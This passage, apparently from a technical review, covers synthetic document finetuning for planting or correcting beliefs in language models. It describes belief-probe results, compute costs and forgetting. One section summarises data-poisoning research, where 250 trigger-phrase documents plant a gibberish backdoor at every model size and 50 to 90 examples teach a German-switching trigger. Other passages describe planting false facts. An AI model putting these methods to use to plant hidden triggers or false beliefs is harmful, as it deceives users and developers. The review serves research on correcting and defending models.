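6. It criticises and revises every draft, removing leftover placeholders and any statement that contradicts the universe context.
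7. The developer trains the target model to predict the next token throughout the finished documents.

Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents for one claim. Five key facts, with 40 document types per fact, 20 ideas per type and ten drafts per idea, would make that many.

A model that has just read 40,000 documents about cakes tends to bring up cakes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, saw this after they planted a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio won approval. The trained model could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. They reduced the problem in two ways. They mixed in one ordinary web page for every synthetic document, and they put the same short tag at the start of each synthetic document and left it out of the loss:

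loss = −Σ log p(x_t | tag, x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over the tokens of the document only

The tag precedes every synthetic document, and the model reads it but isn't trained to produce it. Because the tag never appears in normal use, the model learns to associate raising the subject with the tag, while the knowledge carries over to ordinary conversations. Training the model on the tag as well as the document weakened the planted belief, and leaving out the web pages made the model mention the subject more often. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise reports that mixing in unrelated pretraining text reduced the bias towards the planted subject in a model's internal activity.

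### Which claims took hold

Wang and colleagues planted 12 false claims in models that included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Four claims were about events after the models' training data ended, four were about earlier events, and four were plainly absurd, such as that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. They define a model's "belief" in a claim as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, which they tested with multiple-choice and open questions. In their hardest test, they showed the model full descriptions of both the true and the false version and asked which was more likely.

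The models adopted most of the claims, but their scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. When given both laws side by side, it identified the cubic one as false.

More documents strengthened belief in every model tested. On Llama, more passes through the same documents also strengthened belief, and updating all the weights worked better than LoRA. Stronger models were no more resistant. Belief in the absurd claims was roughly the same in Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

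The original post reported a drastic improvement from the revision step. In June 2025 the team added a note that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts were therefore inconsistent with that context, and revision had been correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly, and the other results did not change.

One of their smaller experiments is closer to correction because the facts were true. They gathered real news reports about events after Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data ended and compared them with synthetic documents on the same events, using equal numbers of tokens. The synthetic documents taught the model about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better, but again the model was mostly learning new facts rather than correcting errors.

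### Does the model believe it?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that beliefs planted this way would be brittle. He compared the models to party members in the Soviet Union, who could repeat *Pravda* in the right settings without believing it. Sam Marks, who had proposed the SDF project, replied that the chatbot's answers changed even though the training text looked like web pages and did not teach it to recite anything. Both considered brittleness an empirical question, and Marks thought it could go either way.

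Slocum and colleagues, with Marks among them, then tested it in detail. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each. The facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
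| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each fact. The other was AlphaEdit, a model-editing method that computes a change to the weights directly.

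The tests of generality used tasks that depended on the planted fact without asking about it. For the cake claim, the tasks were writing code for a smart oven, describing heat-safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Both SDF and prompting led models to use the planted claim in most of these tasks, with weaker results for egregious facts. SDF models also gave the planted answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. AlphaEdit often changed only one aspect or consequence of a fact.

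AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage here because it is designed to replace one object with another in a short sentence, such as 350°F with 450°F. The researchers had to split each multi-paragraph description into sentences of that form. Using several rewrites of each sentence did not consistently help. The result is evidence against using AlphaEdit for complicated claims, but weaker evidence about single-word corrections.

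Prompting worked less well than SDF when the researchers challenged the models. They told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious facts, and often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens about whether its planted beliefs were correct, it seldom switched between accepting and rejecting them partway through.

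The internal evidence is more mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge, and after SDF it usually classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. For a harder test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes to separate true from false across these and 20 untouched topics, holding out one topic at a time. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

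A probe can succeed without detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web text does, and the probes may have detected that difference instead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further possibility that a model may be playing a role or may hold the planted belief only in certain contexts. Either could explain why the haiku-sized model used the cubic law and then rejected it.

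The difference between prompting and SDF matters in practice for corrections. Putting a true statement in the prompt can work quite well for routine tasks, but a model that learned the opposite in training may abandon it when a user objects.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, testing 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more documents. When the amount of training stayed fixed, training repeatedly on a few thousand documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000, but only for the plausible facts. For a false claim that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief on open questions from 80 to 50 percent.

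The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them, down to a single prompt that asked for paraphrases of the universe context. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on harder tests of how well the belief fitted into the model's wider knowledge. A developer who checked a correction only with direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that paraphrases were enough.

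Consistency with the universe context and clear statements of the claim also helped a lot, while realism mattered much less. Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written and still changed its answers after training on them. The apparent reliability of the sources also had little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, made no difference to belief, though replacing technical language with plain language lowered belief on some tests. A developer therefore can't count on a model learning a correction just because it cites a better authority than the myth does.

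The researchers put a notice at the top of every document warning that it was synthetic and would make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious facts but, surprisingly, had little or no effect on the others. Corrective documents that retell a myth at length under the heading "False" may therefore strengthen it. It seems safer to describe the truth in detail and mention the error briefly, where the text needs to explain what has changed.

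A system prompt telling the model to pretend that the false claims were true did block them. When researchers trained a model on conversations with this prompt, the claims did not carry over to normal use. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed the model's role-play but not its ordinary answers. A correction presented as a game or a hypothetical could likewise fail to change those answers.

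The pipeline's main practical limit is that each claim, or set of claims, needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this with a single run that covers thousands of facts. Before each document, they placed the fact it relied on in a marked field of the prompt. After training, they put a new false fact in that field and checked whether Qwen3-8B acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after 10,000.

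The resulting beliefs gave way to pushback more easily than those from ordinary SDF. They also depend on the prompt, so the method does not correct the weights. It might still suit a developer with a long and changing list of corrections, who could supply the relevant one with each question.

### Whether nearby beliefs move too

If training changes what a model believes about oven temperatures, its estimates of energy use and burn risk should change too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to look for such changes in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. The study trained the models on three of Wang and colleagues' absurd claims. For each claim, it scored the claim itself, 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, and the negations of those statements. A score near 1 means that the probe classifies a statement as true.

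| Planted claim | Model | The claim | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Bad baking advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| A new dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics varies by place | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
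| Mathematics varies by place | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The planted claim rose in every run. Its consequences rose in all three runs of the smaller model but in only one run of the larger one. The smaller model also shifted on unrelated statements that should not have changed, so some of what looks like sensible spread was probably imprecision.

The scores are noisy. Before any training, the probe on the smaller model gave 0.68 to the claim that mathematics varies by place, which seems too high to reflect what the model believed. Some of the consequences also followed only weakly from the claims. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it only slightly more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. Both problems may partly explain why spread looks weaker here than in Slocum and colleagues' work, where a much larger model had to use the claim itself in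 a task.

Training on the false claims also weakened the distinction between true and false statements in general. In the 8B model, the average gap between the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking dialogues and ordinary assistant conversations did not change the gap, and the study takes this as evidence that falsehood caused the drop. But training on mathematics problems, which were not false, reduced the gap to 0.75. A set of true synthetic documents would have been a better control and would also have shown whether a correction has this side effect.

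A correction seems to spread less to questions further from its training documents. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, though the training still changed their results on a separate test of gender bias. A developer who needs a correction to carry over to a distant topic would do well to write documents about that topic.

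Synthetic documents often contain invented companies and people, and models trained on them become more likely to accept other invented things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this clearly unwanted kind of spread reality drift. They used SDF to give Qwen3-14B hidden habits, such as a concern for animal welfare. The trained models assigned Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53 percent chance, up from 3 percent.

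They blame the common practice of training a finished chatbot on the documents. Their alternative, grafting, trains the base model, the version that has been through pretraining only, and then adds the resulting weight change to the chatbot:

θ_corrected = θ_chatbot + Δ, where Δ is the change that SDF made to the base model

With five planted false facts, ordinary SDF cut the chatbot's average score on ability tests from 79 to 64, while grafting left it at 78. Grafting instilled the false facts somewhat less strongly, with a belief score of 82 against 93 for ordinary SDF. The masked tag also removed much of the reality drift, but it weakened the trained habits. Wang and colleagues reported better results for SDF, with almost no loss of ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama, though they found a large loss in GPT-4o-mini.

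Corrective documents can avoid part of this problem. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, including invented experts and institutions did not strengthen the models' beliefs, so a developer can leave them out and write about real ovens and cookery schools.

### From planting falsehoods to restoring truths

The case for using SDF to correct errors is made by analogy. If documents can persuade a model of something false, similar documents should persuade it of something true. The truth should be easier to teach in some ways, because it is more likely to agree with what the model has already read. A cubic law of gravity conflicts with what the model has read about orbits and tides, and the model's belief in it broke down when researchers made the model compare it with the real law. A correction that gives a baking temperature as 350°F would instead fit the recipes the model has seen. The model may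 even store the correct fact but fail to produce it, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts from Wikipedia.

Entrenched errors could still be hard to correct. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well how strongly a planted fact would take hold from the probability the model gave it beforehand, with r² near 0.6 on most measures. If the same holds for true facts, a correction will be hardest where the margin starts far below zero. Thousands of pages may repeat a common myth, and a conspiracy theory comes with supporting claims that make the truth seem inconsistent with the model's other knowledge. A developer could measure the margin first and plan for more documents, and more varied ones, where it is very negative.

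In experiments on planted beliefs, those taught through SDF resisted argument, which suggests that a correction could last but a bad one would be hard to undo. Wang and colleagues put the full true account in the system prompt of models that had learned a falsehood. The models then chose the true option in multiple-choice questions, but their open-ended answers shifted much less. Further training on mathematical reasoning did not weaken the planted beliefs, so a correction taught this way might also survive later training on other subjects.

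Neither of those experiments trained a model back to the truth. The closest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's work on capitals, where short true statements reversed the planted answers but, in one version, ruined the model's ability to use the capitals in a game. Varied documents might have avoided that damage, since they give a model practice in applying a fact as well as stating it. To test this, researchers could plant the 450°F claim with one set of documents and restore 350°F with a second set of the same size, while a control model receives true documents in both rounds. If the corrected model wrote oven code and planned bakery budgets as well as the control, that would be much stronger evidence that the correction worked than a correct answer about the temperature.

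## What correction costs beside the original training

Training a model on 40,000 synthetic documents to change one belief takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in pretraining. For a small model, it takes a few hours on one GPU. Writing the documents and repeating later stages of training can cost far more, so the total cost depends heavily on whether a developer corrects errors one at a time or many at once.

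### Six operations per weight

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains this estimate using a single weight matrix W. The model first multiplies an input x by W. Working back from the loss, the training program then calculates how the loss depends on x, which it needs for the earlier layers, and on W, which it needs to update W. Each of these three calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so training takes six operations per weight for each token. Running a finished model needs only the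 first calculation, or about two operations per weight for each token. The estimate omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which can be significant for very long texts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. An estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token gives almost exactly the same total.

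If a developer corrects a model by training all its weights, N is the same in both stages and cancels out:

C_correction / C_pretraining ≈ D_correction / D_pretraining

### One correction

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each planted fact. At an assumed 500 tokens each, these 80,000 documents contain 40 million tokens. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* puts the pretraining data at about 15 trillion tokens, so one such correction would take about 1/375,000 of the pretraining compute. The card also gives the GPU time for each model in the family, on Nvidia's H100 chips:

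| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | One correction at the same rate (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.46 million | 3.9 |
| 70 billion | 7.0 million | 19 |
| 405 billion | 30.84 million | 82 |

Assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the training run costs about $12 for the smallest model and $250 for the largest. These figures are rough because GPU time does not follow the compute formula exactly. By that formula, the largest model's pretraining performed about 2.5 times as many operations per GPU-hour as the smallest model's.

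Some corrections would need less training. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, 10,000 synthetic documents were usually enough. Training the smallest model on that many documents and an equal number of web pages would take about an hour.

### What LoRA does and does not save

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so the training program can skip most of the calculation of how to update them. It still has to run the whole model forwards and pass information back through its layers. For a square matrix of width d and added matrices of rank r, a number that sets how small they are, Thinking Machines' count gives

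LoRA compute / full compute = (2d² + 6dr) / 3d²

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, this is 67 percent, so the 3.9 GPU-hours in the example would fall to about 2.6 at best.

LoRA saves much more memory than compute. Full training with Adam, a standard method for updating weights, stores four numbers per weight: its value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with 7 billion parameters needs at least 112 gigabytes. LoRA stores gradients and running averages only for the matrices it adds, which cuts the total to about 29 gigabytes, according to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). A correction that would otherwise need several GPUs may then fit on one.

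Training with LoRA may not be faster, though. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three small models on an Nvidia A100 and found LoRA slower on all of them. With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, one forward and backward pass over short texts took 142 milliseconds with LoRA and 104 without it. The GPU processes the added matrices as separate small jobs, one after another, which adds a delay that can outweigh the time saved on a small model. The potential saving is greater on larger models.

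LoRA also doesn't reduce the number of documents a correction needs. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning if the added matrices covered all the layers. But updating all the weights worked better for Wang and colleagues' planted beliefs.

### Costs outside the training run

The token ratio covers only the training run. The table compares the 40-million-token run, set to 1, with other work that a correction may require. All quantities except the numbers of pretraining tokens and fine-tuning examples are assumptions.

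| Task | Assumed amount of work | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the 80,000 documents | 40 million tokens | 1 |
| Testing the model | 1,000 answers, 1,000 tokens each including the prompt | 0.01 |
| Writing and revising 40,000 documents with a model of the same size | 40 million tokens written, 120 million read | 1.3 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter writer and an 8-billion-parameter target | As above | 12 |
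| Repeating the later fine-tuning | 25 million examples of 500 tokens | 310 |
| Running the model once over all its pretraining data to trace the error | 15 trillion tokens | 125,000 |

Writing the documents can take more compute than training on them, because the model that writes them processes its instructions and the background description again for every draft. Storing and reusing the shared part of that calculation would save much of the compute. Skipping the revision step would also save much of it, but would lower quality modestly.

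A developer could also write fewer documents and train on them several times. Earlier scaling studies assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, so n documents can never be worth more than n/(1 − δ) new ones, or four times the original set when δ = 0.75. But *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that too much repetition eventually raises the loss on the target material.

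The web pages in the example are a form of replay and already make up half of the training tokens. A developer who used one web page for every three synthetic documents would shorten the training run by a third, but might see more of the side effects that Slocum and colleagues added the pages to prevent.

A few questions may reveal that a model recommends the wrong oven temperature, but tracing that advice to its sources can take far more compute. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, estimates the compute needed for two approaches. One compares the model's internal activity on the output in question with its activity on every training example. This requires running the model over the whole dataset, which takes about a third as much compute as pretraining. The other compares gradients, the weight changes that each example would cause,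 and takes about as much compute as pretraining. Developers can write corrective documents without such a trace, and a plain text search can often find a distinctive phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

Testing uses little compute, but someone has to write the questions and decide which answers are right. For an obscure legal or medical error, the expert's time may well cost more than the GPU time.

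Repeating later training is by far the largest cost a developer might actually face. After pretraining Llama 3, Meta fine-tuned it in several rounds on instructions and on comparisons between answers, and the model card lists more than 25 million synthetic examples. A developer who corrects the base model may need to repeat those rounds to get a usable chatbot again. The figure of 310 assumes one pass over 500-token examples and excludes the cost of generating them. A developer can avoid this expense by training the finished chatbot directly or by using Nutter and colleagues' grafting method.

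### From one error to thousands

If every error needed its own 40 million tokens, a developer could correct 3,750 errors with 1 percent of the pretraining compute. It would take 375,000 corrections to use as much compute as pretraining did.

Correcting outdated facts could take more data than the original training. Training on 80,000 documents for each of Thede and colleagues' 506,035 Wikidata questions would take 20 trillion tokens, more than Llama 3's pretraining used. The researchers trained on short answers instead, which takes far less training but gives a model much less practice in using each fact.

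When later training has to be repeated, batching becomes much more important. Here are three ways to correct 1,000 errors:

| Procedure | Training tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors without repeating later training | 40 billion | 0.27% |
| Correct them together, then repeat later training once | 52.5 billion | 0.35% |
| Repeat later training after every correction | 12.5 trillion | 84% |

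Correcting more than about 1,200 errors with the last procedure would cost more than pretraining. Retraining the model on filtered data would then look reasonable by comparison.

Correcting 1,000 errors in one run reduces the number of documents needed only if each document addresses more than one error. Wang and colleagues did this with one set of baking documents that covered both the oven temperature and the butter. If ten related corrections could share 80,000 documents, each correction would need 4 million tokens, and 3.75 million such corrections would use as many tokens as pretraining. Unrelated errors are harder to combine, because few natural documents mention both oven temperatures and the capital of Australia.

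A large batch of corrections may also exceed LoRA's capacity. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. On Llama 3.1 8B, a large set of LoRA matrices has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits, or 35 corrections of 40 million tokens each. The true limit should be much higher, because a model can learn a correction without memorising every word of the documents. Beyond the limit, LoRA keeps learning, but less efficiently than full fine-tuning.

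### The upfront cost of editing

Model editing needs far less text per fact. MEMIT, a method that computes weight changes for a batch of facts, can work from a single sentence for each. But before its first edit, it has to record how the layers it will change respond to ordinary text, so it can keep those responses nearly the same.

To prepare a model for editing, MEMIT's developers used about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia for each edited layer. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that this takes 36 hours for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one Nvidia A6000 GPU, and about 40 hours for Llama 2 7B. GPT-J's total covers six layers at six hours each. If each layer takes a full run of the model over the text, the preparation uses about 2.2 times as much compute as training the same model on the 80,000 documents. However,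 each model needs it only once, for all batches of edits.

Gupta and colleagues showed that nearly all of MEMIT's precomputation is unnecessary. MEMIT's formula requires inverting a matrix built from the model's recorded responses to tokens. In GPT-J, each response is a list of 16,384 numbers, so the matrix has 16,384 rows and columns. Each token contributes at most one independent direction, so about 16,384 tokens could be enough to make the matrix invertible. The original procedure used about 2,700 times as many.

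Using only the minimum number of tokens produced worse edits. With twice the minimum, GPT-J did about as well as with all 44 million tokens, while MEMIT on Llama 2 sometimes needed more. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which lets a developer start editing within minutes. For GPT-J, that is about 164,000 tokens, less than 0.4 percent of the original amount.

Their tests inserted false facts from CounterFact, in batches of up to 1,024, rather than correcting errors the models had learned in training. They also did not test many successive batches or check whether the smaller sample makes damage to a model's general abilities more likely, both of which a developer who edits a model every week would need to know.

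### Whether larger models need more documents

If the same 80,000 documents corrected a fact in every model, a model with ten times as many parameters would need ten times the compute for the correction, because training on each token takes 6N operations, where N is the number of parameters. The correction would still tend to be a smaller share of pretraining compute for larger models, since developers usually train them on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline, the correction would take 1/500 of the pretraining compute for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1/50,000 for one with 100 billion.

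The best evidence that the number of documents can stay the same comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

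The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text for the two smaller models made little difference. In fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo to learn to switch to German after a trigger, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

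An attacker's trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the clean data contains almost nothing that counteracts the attack. Correcting a learned error is different because it has to displace an existing answer. The margin starts near zero for the attacker but may start far below zero for the developer.

A correction also has to generalise more widely than a backdoor, which should respond only to its trigger. Souly and colleagues tested some of their models with phrases that resembled the trigger and counted it as a success if the backdoor did not activate. A correction that worked for only one phrase would be a failure, and making it general may take many more documents than planting a backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

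A smaller experiment in the same study did remove a planted behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German trigger from 90 or 180 examples to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 percent. With Pythia-6.9B, an open model that had learned the trigger in resumed pretraining, 2,000 such examples brought the rate close to zero.

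Removing a simple behaviour may take about as many examples as installing it, at least when the behaviour is recent. Targeted examples also seem much more efficient than unrelated text. In another test, continued fine-tuning on harmless data nearly eliminated a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, but only after 100,000 examples. However, "answer in English" is one rule that covers every prompt, so it is easier to teach than a fact that a model must apply differently in each setting.

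The number of examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of examples needed for the German trigger fell from 90 to 20. Larger steps can do more damage elsewhere in the model, so a developer can't assume that this reduction is harmless.

So far, there is no sign that planting a false belief takes more documents in a larger model. Wang and colleagues found stronger models no more resistant to absurd claims, and in *KARLA* larger models adapted faster to revised facts. Neither result measures how the number of documents needed to correct an error from pretraining changes with model size. Researchers could measure this by choosing a myth shared by models of several sizes in one family and counting the documents needed to bring each model's margin above zero.

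### Heavily trained models

In a test by Souly and colleagues, more pretraining did not make a model slower to learn a new behavior. They used three versions of Pythia-6.9B, saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. With the learning rate held equal, all three learned the language switch after four batches of poisoned text.

Learning a whole subject is another matter. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on web text and then on computer code or mathematics. They fitted the loss on the new subject to

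L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages and the other symbols are positive constants. More pretraining gives the model a better start, because D₁^(−α₁) shrinks. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each later token helps less. If the exponent went from −0.10 to −0.08, for example, doubling the new text would cut the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 5.4 percent instead of 6.7.

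The exact formula is in dispute. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fitted it to other data and found that a rival formula better predicted the losses of larger runs. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025), the loss caused by switching to a new kind of text was the same across model sizes, which suggests that size alone does not make the switch harder. All these studies measured average loss on a subject, usually after billions of tokens, rather than whether a particular error was corrected.

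Heavy pretraining may also make correction harder because it leaves the model more easily damaged. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens ended up about 2 percent worse on standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. The researchers also added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models, and the noise harmed predictions more in models that had trained longer.

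Smaller training steps reduce this damage but also limit what the model learns, so a heavily trained model might need more corrective text, more replay or both. The problem appeared in OLMo-1B at roughly 2,500 pretraining tokens per parameter. It did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not establish that this ratio is what matters. If it is, small models with very long pretraining would take little compute to train on a correction, but would be unusually easy to damage in the process.

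## What else changes when a model is corrected

A training step that corrects one answer changes weights that the model also uses for other answers. Over many steps, this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill. Developers can limit forgetting in several ways, though some would also preserve the error. Training on unfamiliar facts can also produce new false answers elsewhere, and training on answers that a model would rate as false can lead it to give hostile or dishonest answers to unrelated questions.

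### Why one answer moves another

Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on a corrective example, and g_old the gradient of the loss on something the model already gets right. A small training step of size η on the correction changes the old loss by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_new · g_old)

Training on the new answer also improves the old one if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and makes the old one worse if it is negative. Gradient Episodic Memory, a method from 2017, keeps examples of earlier tasks and checks each training step against them. When a step conflicts with a stored example, the method uses the nearest step that does not (*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, 2026). The method can protect only what the developer has examples of.

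Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer an account of which facts are most at risk. They treat a model's memory as a matrix that links a representation of each subject, its key k, to an answer. One step that teaches answer a for subject j changes the score of answer y for another subject h by

Δs_y(h) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

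Here u_y is the output direction for answer y, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If a model learns that the invented town Bergadena is in Greece, its answer for Milan also shifts towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly.

The researchers tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, and others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million facts, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Names that combined both kinds of fragment caused losses between the two. If the model had run out of storage, the codes should have done about as much damage as the realistic names.

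These facts filled gaps rather than correcting errors, but the formula applies to both. It suggests that a correction about knuckle cracking is most likely to disturb what the model knows about joints and arthritis, so a locality test should start with those topics. The model should also lose facts with small margins first. In a related experiment with real facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had always answered correctly and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only under some prompts.

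### Limiting how far the weights move

An early remedy restricts the weights directly. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, minimised the loss on a set of changed facts under the condition

max_i |θ_i − θ_i⁰| ≤ δ

so that no weight θ_i could move more than δ from its original value θ_i⁰. They worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, and planted falsehoods such as moving an Antarctic glacier to Asia. Before the change, the smaller BERT answered 50.5 percent of the test questions correctly. The researchers then changed 32 facts by training only its last layer:

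| | Changed facts | All other facts |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| With the limit | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| With the limit, plus unchanged facts in each batch | 74.3% | 46.5% |

The limit prevented most of the damage, and the mixed batches added little. The method worked less well when it changed more facts at once. With 512 changed facts, training the first layer under the limit left accuracy on the other facts at only 21.1 percent.

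A single limit treats every weight alike, although some matter more to existing knowledge. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, replaces it with a weighted penalty:

L = L_new + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

F_i estimates the importance of weight i from squared gradients on old examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies a flaw in this estimate. An example that the model fits well has a small gradient, so it adds little to F_i and the penalty does little to protect it, even though later training can still make the model forget it. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient with respect to the answer's score has size 1 − p. An answer with a probability of 0.97 therefore contributes 0.03², or 0.0009, while one at 0.50 contributes 0.25, nearly 280 times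 as much.

Kaplan and colleagues compared several remedies in one setting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy on those facts peaked at about 93 percent before the model began to learn the new ones.

| Method | Old facts at the end | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
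| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Penalty on changes in the model's outputs | 90.8% | 93.4% |

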